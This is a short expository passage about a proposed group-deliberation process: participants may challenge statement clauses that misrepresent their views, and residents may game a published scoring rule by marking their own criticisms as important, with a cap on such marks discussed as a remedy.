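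The same proposal would also let each participant challenge up to three clauses per round as misrepresenting what they had said, with a higher limit for people from small clusters. Dev and Eve could then object to a statement that distorts their view, even if they lost the vote on it. This process is only a design so far, and its value would depend on whether anyone had to act on the challenges.

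Publishing the rule also makes it easier to manipulate. A resident who knows that a draft loses points for omitting an important criticism has a reason to mark all of her own criticisms as important. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people would learn to influence even a complex system through repeated use, and they call for research on detecting insincere contributions. The town could publish its weights and limit how many criticisms each person may mark as important, but residents would then have to agree on the limit.
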